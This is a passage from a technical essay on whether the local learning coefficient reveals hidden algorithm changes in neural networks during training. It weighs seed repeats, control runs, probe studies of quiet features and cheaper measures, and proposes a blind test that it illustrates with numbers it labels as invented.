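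Behaviour changed as well. As the heads of the main network divided the numbers, the loss fell on lists like those in training, but not on lists whose numbers were closer together. A plot of the ordinary loss would therefore have shown a change. The LLC also showed that the more accurate arrangement was more degenerate, so the network did not have to trade simplicity for accuracy. The LLC still fell when Urdshals and Urdshals trained the network without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights cannot be the only cause of the fall.

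## Deciding whether a change in the estimate is a change of algorithm

The LLC estimate rose as the language model formed induction heads but fell as the heads of the list-sorting network specialised. A researcher who accepts both rises and falls as signs of reorganisation will find one in almost any training run. A claim of detection should therefore predict the direction of the change in advance. It should also pass five checks:

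1. The networks or checkpoints behave alike in a stated sense: same loss, same outputs on the tested inputs, or same outputs on all inputs. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because a network's scores can change while its answers stay the same.
2. The change appears in several training runs with different random seeds.
3. The change is clearly larger than in a control run with the same sampler settings and no known internal change.
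4. Another method, such as a probe, an ablation or a comparison with a known circuit, finds a change of mechanism at the same point.
5. Cheaper measures, such as weight norm, effective rank or Hessian statistics, do not show the change equally well.

A change that passes the first three checks is real and unusual, but it could still come from a rescaling of the weights, for example. The evidence of mechanism links it to a change of algorithm. If a measure that takes less compute, such as weight norm, shows the same change, the detection may still be correct, but the LLC wasn't needed for it.

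### Repeating the training as well as the measurement

Hoogland and colleagues also repeated the training with different seeds, because running several sampling chains from the same weights does not show whether another training run would develop in the same way. The difference between seeds can be large. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) studies how networks handle conflicting information in their context. An intervention on each network's internals gives a number between 0 and 1 that indicates which way its readout leans. In one result, a circuit formed near step 4,600, and the readout's lean reversed near step 12,000 while accuracy stayed the same. Researchers would hope to detect this kind of hidden change with the LLC.

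The experiments covered 25 training configurations with three seeds each. In 13 of them, the measure differed by more than 0.3 between seeds, and in eight the direction in which the readout leaned depended on the seed. Within a single run, the measure's standard deviation between checkpoints was typically only 0.069. A precise estimate from one run could therefore be wrong for another run of the same configuration.

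### A control run without the transition

An experiment posted on an internet forum in 2026 combined repeated seeds with a control. It used a *toy model of superposition*, a small network that compresses several features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. If x is the list of features, W the matrix of weights and b a list of adjustable offsets, the output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Most features are zero in any one example, so the network can store more than two of them with little interference, which researchers call superposition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* connected the LLC to this model's transitions between solutions that arrange the features as the corners of different polygons.

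The forum experiment looked for a late event in training, when the effective rank of W jumps from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank weights directions by their strength, so two equally strong directions give a value of 2. By one common formula, a value of 1.81 means that one direction is about two and a half times as strong as the other.

Only about a quarter of 20 training runs that differed only by seed showed the textbook plateau followed by a jump. At that rate, someone who trained five networks would see no textbook jump almost a quarter of the time. About one in five runs got permanently stuck in a worse solution.

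When a clean jump occurred, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. This is evidence that the LLC responds to the jump, though it comes from only about five of the 20 runs.

The control lowered sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero, from 0.7 to 0.3. At 0.3 the network keeps exactly two features and no such transition takes place, yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as far as it did at 0.7. The LLC also followed the late rank jump rather than the emergence of the features, which came much earlier, around step 700. The experimenter concluded that drift in the LLC is not a reliable sign of circuit formation and recommended using the LLC only to confirm what other measures show.

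The control changed the data as well as removing the transition, which weakens the threefold drift as evidence. Neubauer and Assis, who trained 4,000 networks of this kind at ten levels of sparsity, warn against comparing LLC estimates across levels. Each feature is active in 70% of examples at a sparsity of 0.3, but in only 30% at 0.7. A weight change that affects one feature therefore raises the average loss about 2.3 times as much at 0.3 as at 0.7, or about 5.4 times as much if it matters only when two independent features are active together. Weak directions contribute to the estimate in proportion to their steepness, so the change in data alone might explain a threefold difference in drift.

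The networks in the same experiment that got stuck at a sparsity of 0.7 are a better control, because they had the same data, architecture and settings as those that jumped. If the LLC drifted as far in the stuck networks as in those that jumped, the drift would be a false alarm that the data could not explain.

The experiment also does not establish whether the rank jump was hidden from behaviour. Neubauer and Assis found that networks tend to settle at certain levels of loss, and that networks with a lower loss generally have a higher LLC estimate. If the loss dropped at the rank jump, a plot of the loss would have shown the jump as well.

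Runs that fail to learn can also provide a control. In one experiment, researchers took two different mathematical groups, each with its own multiplication table for the same elements, and trained small networks only on the entries where the tables agree. A network could then complete the table in either way, or in neither. The LLC fell sharply when a network learned one of the two tables, but it also fell in some networks that learned neither. These falls may be false alarms, or the networks may have found other simple rules that nobody has identified. Failed runs are therefore useful as a control only to the extent that we know the networks learned no such rule.

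### Features that form while the loss is flat

Probes can find internal changes that a network's behaviour does not reveal. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition, binary multiplication and graph search. For six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then dropped abruptly.

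For several tasks, Naidu and colleagues listed quantities that a standard algorithm computes along the way, such as the carry in addition. They trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict each quantity from the network's internal activity. They used 10,000 examples to train the probes and 1,000 others to test them. Even an untrained network's activity contains some information about its input, so they also trained probes on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

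Probes for the carry and several other quantities beat this baseline while the loss was still in its slow phase. Naidu and colleagues call these quantities *quiet features*. They found them both across separate runs with increasing compute and within single training runs. They attribute the slow phase to the tasks being all or nothing. A network that computes only some of the carries still makes errors, so the loss hardly falls until the remaining parts are in place.

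To test whether networks used these features, Naidu and colleagues shifted the internal activity just far enough that the probe gave both answers equal probability. They compared the effect with that of removing a random direction. The table shows the test loss for some of the features.

| Task | Feature | Normal loss | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | Below 0.000001 | 0.031 | Below 0.000001 |
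| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of first number | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of first number | Below 0.000001 | 0.789 | 0.000035 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0122 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |
| Largest-sum run in a list of 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |

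Removing the feature usually did far more damage than removing a random direction. In 16-bit addition, however, removing the next bit of the first number had no effect, even though the probe could read it. The ablations are important because a probe can find information that a network does not need.

The networks in the table had low normal losses, so they had already largely learned their tasks. The ablations are therefore evidence that trained networks rely on the features, but not that the features had any effect during the slow phase. Many quiet features also became harder to read with the probes after the loss had dropped. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations, but they did not investigate this.

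For addition, behaviour stayed the same only in the sense that the loss was roughly constant during the slow phase, and individual answers may still have changed. For multiplication and breadth-first search, the loss fell gradually, so behaviour was already improving.

Naidu and colleagues did not measure the LLC, so we do not know whether it would have detected the quiet features. The small linear network with loss a²(b₁² + b₂²) suggests that it could have, because the LLC of that network rises when the first layer turns on while the second is still off. A feature that the rest of a network does not yet use might raise a behavioural LLC in the same way.

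One could test this by estimating the behavioural LLC at the checkpoints that Naidu and colleagues probed. It should change when the probes begin to succeed and stay level otherwise. Naidu and colleagues call for richer ways to monitor training in the AAAI 2026 version of their study. Probes require a list of quantities to look for, which is available for binary addition but not for most of what a language model does. The LLC does not require such a list, which would be its main advantage if it passed the test.

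### Whether a cheaper measure would have been enough

Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, compared the LLC with four other measures in transformers of five sizes. The networks learned eight tasks, such as sorting and addition, at three levels of difficulty. Billa asked whether each measure changed before, with or after the rise in accuracy.

The LLC changed together with accuracy in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other. The best early signal was RankMe, an effective rank computed from a network's internal activity on 200 examples. In the smallest network, it changed before accuracy in 86% of cases, by a median of about 700 steps. RankMe took about one second per checkpoint, compared with 11 for the LLC. The largest Hessian eigenvalues took about 30 seconds and changed before accuracy in only 17% of cases.

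Billa's sampler settings may explain part of the LLC's poor result. The localisation strength was 10,000, which keeps the samples very close to the trained weights. At nβ = 30, for example, a direction in which the loss rises by c·h² at distance h from those weights would contribute half its true value to the estimate only if c were about 170. With Carroll and colleagues' localisation strength of 0.01, c would need to be only about 0.00017. Directions with small c might therefore have changed earlier without affecting Billa's estimates.

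The finding that RankMe changes before behaviour also needs a control, because every network learned every task and the study has no run in which a capability failed to appear. RankMe fell sharply on all tasks during the first 200 training steps, and a measure that always changes early will tend to precede whatever a network learns later. When two tasks swapped order between network sizes, early RankMe values predicted the swap only 26% of the time. In Pythia language models, RankMe did not consistently change before behaviour.

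Weight norm can be an even simpler alternative. In one informal comparison on modular addition, the weight norm followed nearly the same curve as the LLC while the network grokked. LLC researchers pointed out in reply that the two don't always move together. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the LLC fell late in training while the weight norm rose. In the multiplication-table experiment, which used 10,000 small networks, the LLC helped predict which table a network had learned, but so did the weight norm and the training loss. The LLC was so closely correlated with the training loss that the researchers could not separate their effects.

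Comparing the LLC with Hessian statistics takes more care, because the LLC is at least half the Hessian's rank. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove this bound for any local minimum of an analytic loss in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. Their proof changes coordinates so that the loss splits into a quadratic part and a part that begins with higher powers. The quadratic part contributes exactly half the rank to the LLC, and the other part contributes zero or more. If the LLC and half the rank both rise by 10 at a transition, the change in rank accounts for the whole rise in the LLC.

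A similar comparison is possible for estimates. Muta and Imaizumi discuss an older measure, MacKay's effective dimension, which adds up e/(e + ε) over all the Hessian's eigenvalues e, for a chosen positive ε. A direction with loss c·h² has e = 2c, and its contribution to the LLC estimate in a long chain is

nβc / (2nβc + γ) = ½ · e / (e + γ/(nβ))

If the loss near the trained weights is purely quadratic, a perfect sampler gives an LLC estimate of exactly half MacKay's effective dimension, with ε = γ/(nβ). For Carroll and colleagues' settings, ε is about 0.00033. Researchers can approximate the effective dimension without computing every Hessian eigenvalue. If the LLC estimate differs from half the effective dimension, the difference must come from higher-order terms in the loss or from sampling errors. A claim that the LLC reveals something the Hessian does not should be based on that difference.

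The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, is a cruder substitute. Cullen and colleagues estimate it from 100 random vectors without building the matrix, while each of their LLC estimates takes three chains of about 700 steps. They warn that, away from a minimum, positive and negative curvatures cancel in the trace. For example, the function x² − y² has a trace of zero although it curves in both directions. Such failures can tip a comparison towards the LLC, as they did when curvature measures showed only one of the regression transformer's four stage boundaries.

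### A blind test on networks with identical outputs

A decisive test would use pairs of networks that give the same outputs on all inputs, where only some pairs share an algorithm. The people measuring the LLC would not know which pairs those were.

The pairs could come from deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs are known, from compiled transformers, whose programs are known, or from networks that do modular addition, which has few enough inputs to check them all. The networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, also have few enough inputs to check exhaustively. Two of them draw the same picture of a skull, but the internal representation in one shares the picture's symmetry, while the other, trained by ordinary gradient descent, represents the two sides with separate but entangled pathways.

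In a harder case, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) follows a two-layer linear network along a random walk through weights that all give the same output, while the hidden representations change. If a step on the walk only mixes the hidden directions by an invertible matrix, the exact LLC cannot change. Whoever prepares the test would have to decide beforehand whether two such networks count as using the same algorithm. If they count as using different ones, the exact LLC cannot detect the difference.

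One team would prepare and label the pairs. The networks in each pair should share an architecture, and the team should compare their full outputs on every input. It should base the labels on how the networks were constructed or on experiments on their internals, never on the LLC. Pairs whose label depends on a disputed definition, such as clock and pizza networks for modular addition, are better scored separately.

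The pairs that share an algorithm should include some that are likely to cause false alarms, such as a ReLU network and a copy with rescaled weights. The pairs with different algorithms should include some whose exact LLCs are equal. Failing to detect a difference in these pairs would show a limit of the LLC itself, while failing to detect one in pairs whose exact LLCs differ would suggest a problem with the sampler.

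A second team would receive only the weights, in random order. It could use a separate set of labelled practice pairs to choose its sampler settings and the threshold by which two networks' estimates must differ for the networks to count as different. It would estimate the LLCs with the behavioural loss over all inputs. The team would also compute weight norm, effective rank and Hessian statistics for the same pairs, choose their thresholds in the same way, and submit all its verdicts before seeing the labels.

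Misses and false alarms need separate scores. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for three methods of finding circuits, tested on 16 small transformers whose circuits are known. Missed connections made up between 72% and 81% of each method's errors. One method added the fewest false connections but missed slightly more real ones than another did. A single error count would hide that trade-off.

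To illustrate the scoring with invented numbers, suppose the test has 100 pairs, of which 60 share an algorithm and 40 do not.

| Invented result | LLC | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 60 pairs with the same algorithm | 9 (15%) | 6 (10%) |
| Misses among 40 pairs with different algorithms | 14 (35%) | 16 (40%) |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 77 | 78 |

The LLC gives more correct verdicts than calling every pair the same, which would get 60 right. It detects 26 of the 40 real differences, but if effective rank also detects 21 of those, the LLC adds only five detections to a measure that takes less compute, along with some extra false alarms. The rates are also uncertain because there are so few pairs. Nine false alarms in 60 pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 26%.

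The false alarm rate can also depend on the kind of pair. Suppose 20 of the 60 same-algorithm pairs contain a rescaled copy, and eight of the nine false alarms come from those 20. The false alarm rate is then 40% for pairs with a rescaled copy and 2.5% for the rest, so the team should try putting the weights on a common scale before sampling.

Real differences are far more common in the test than they would be in a typical training run. Suppose someone uses this detector on 1,000 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and the algorithm changes in only 20 of them. At the rates in the table, the detector flags 13 of the 20 real changes and 147 of the other 980 pairs, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If putting the weights on a common scale cut the false alarm rate to 2.5% without changing the number of misses, about a third of the alarms would be correct.
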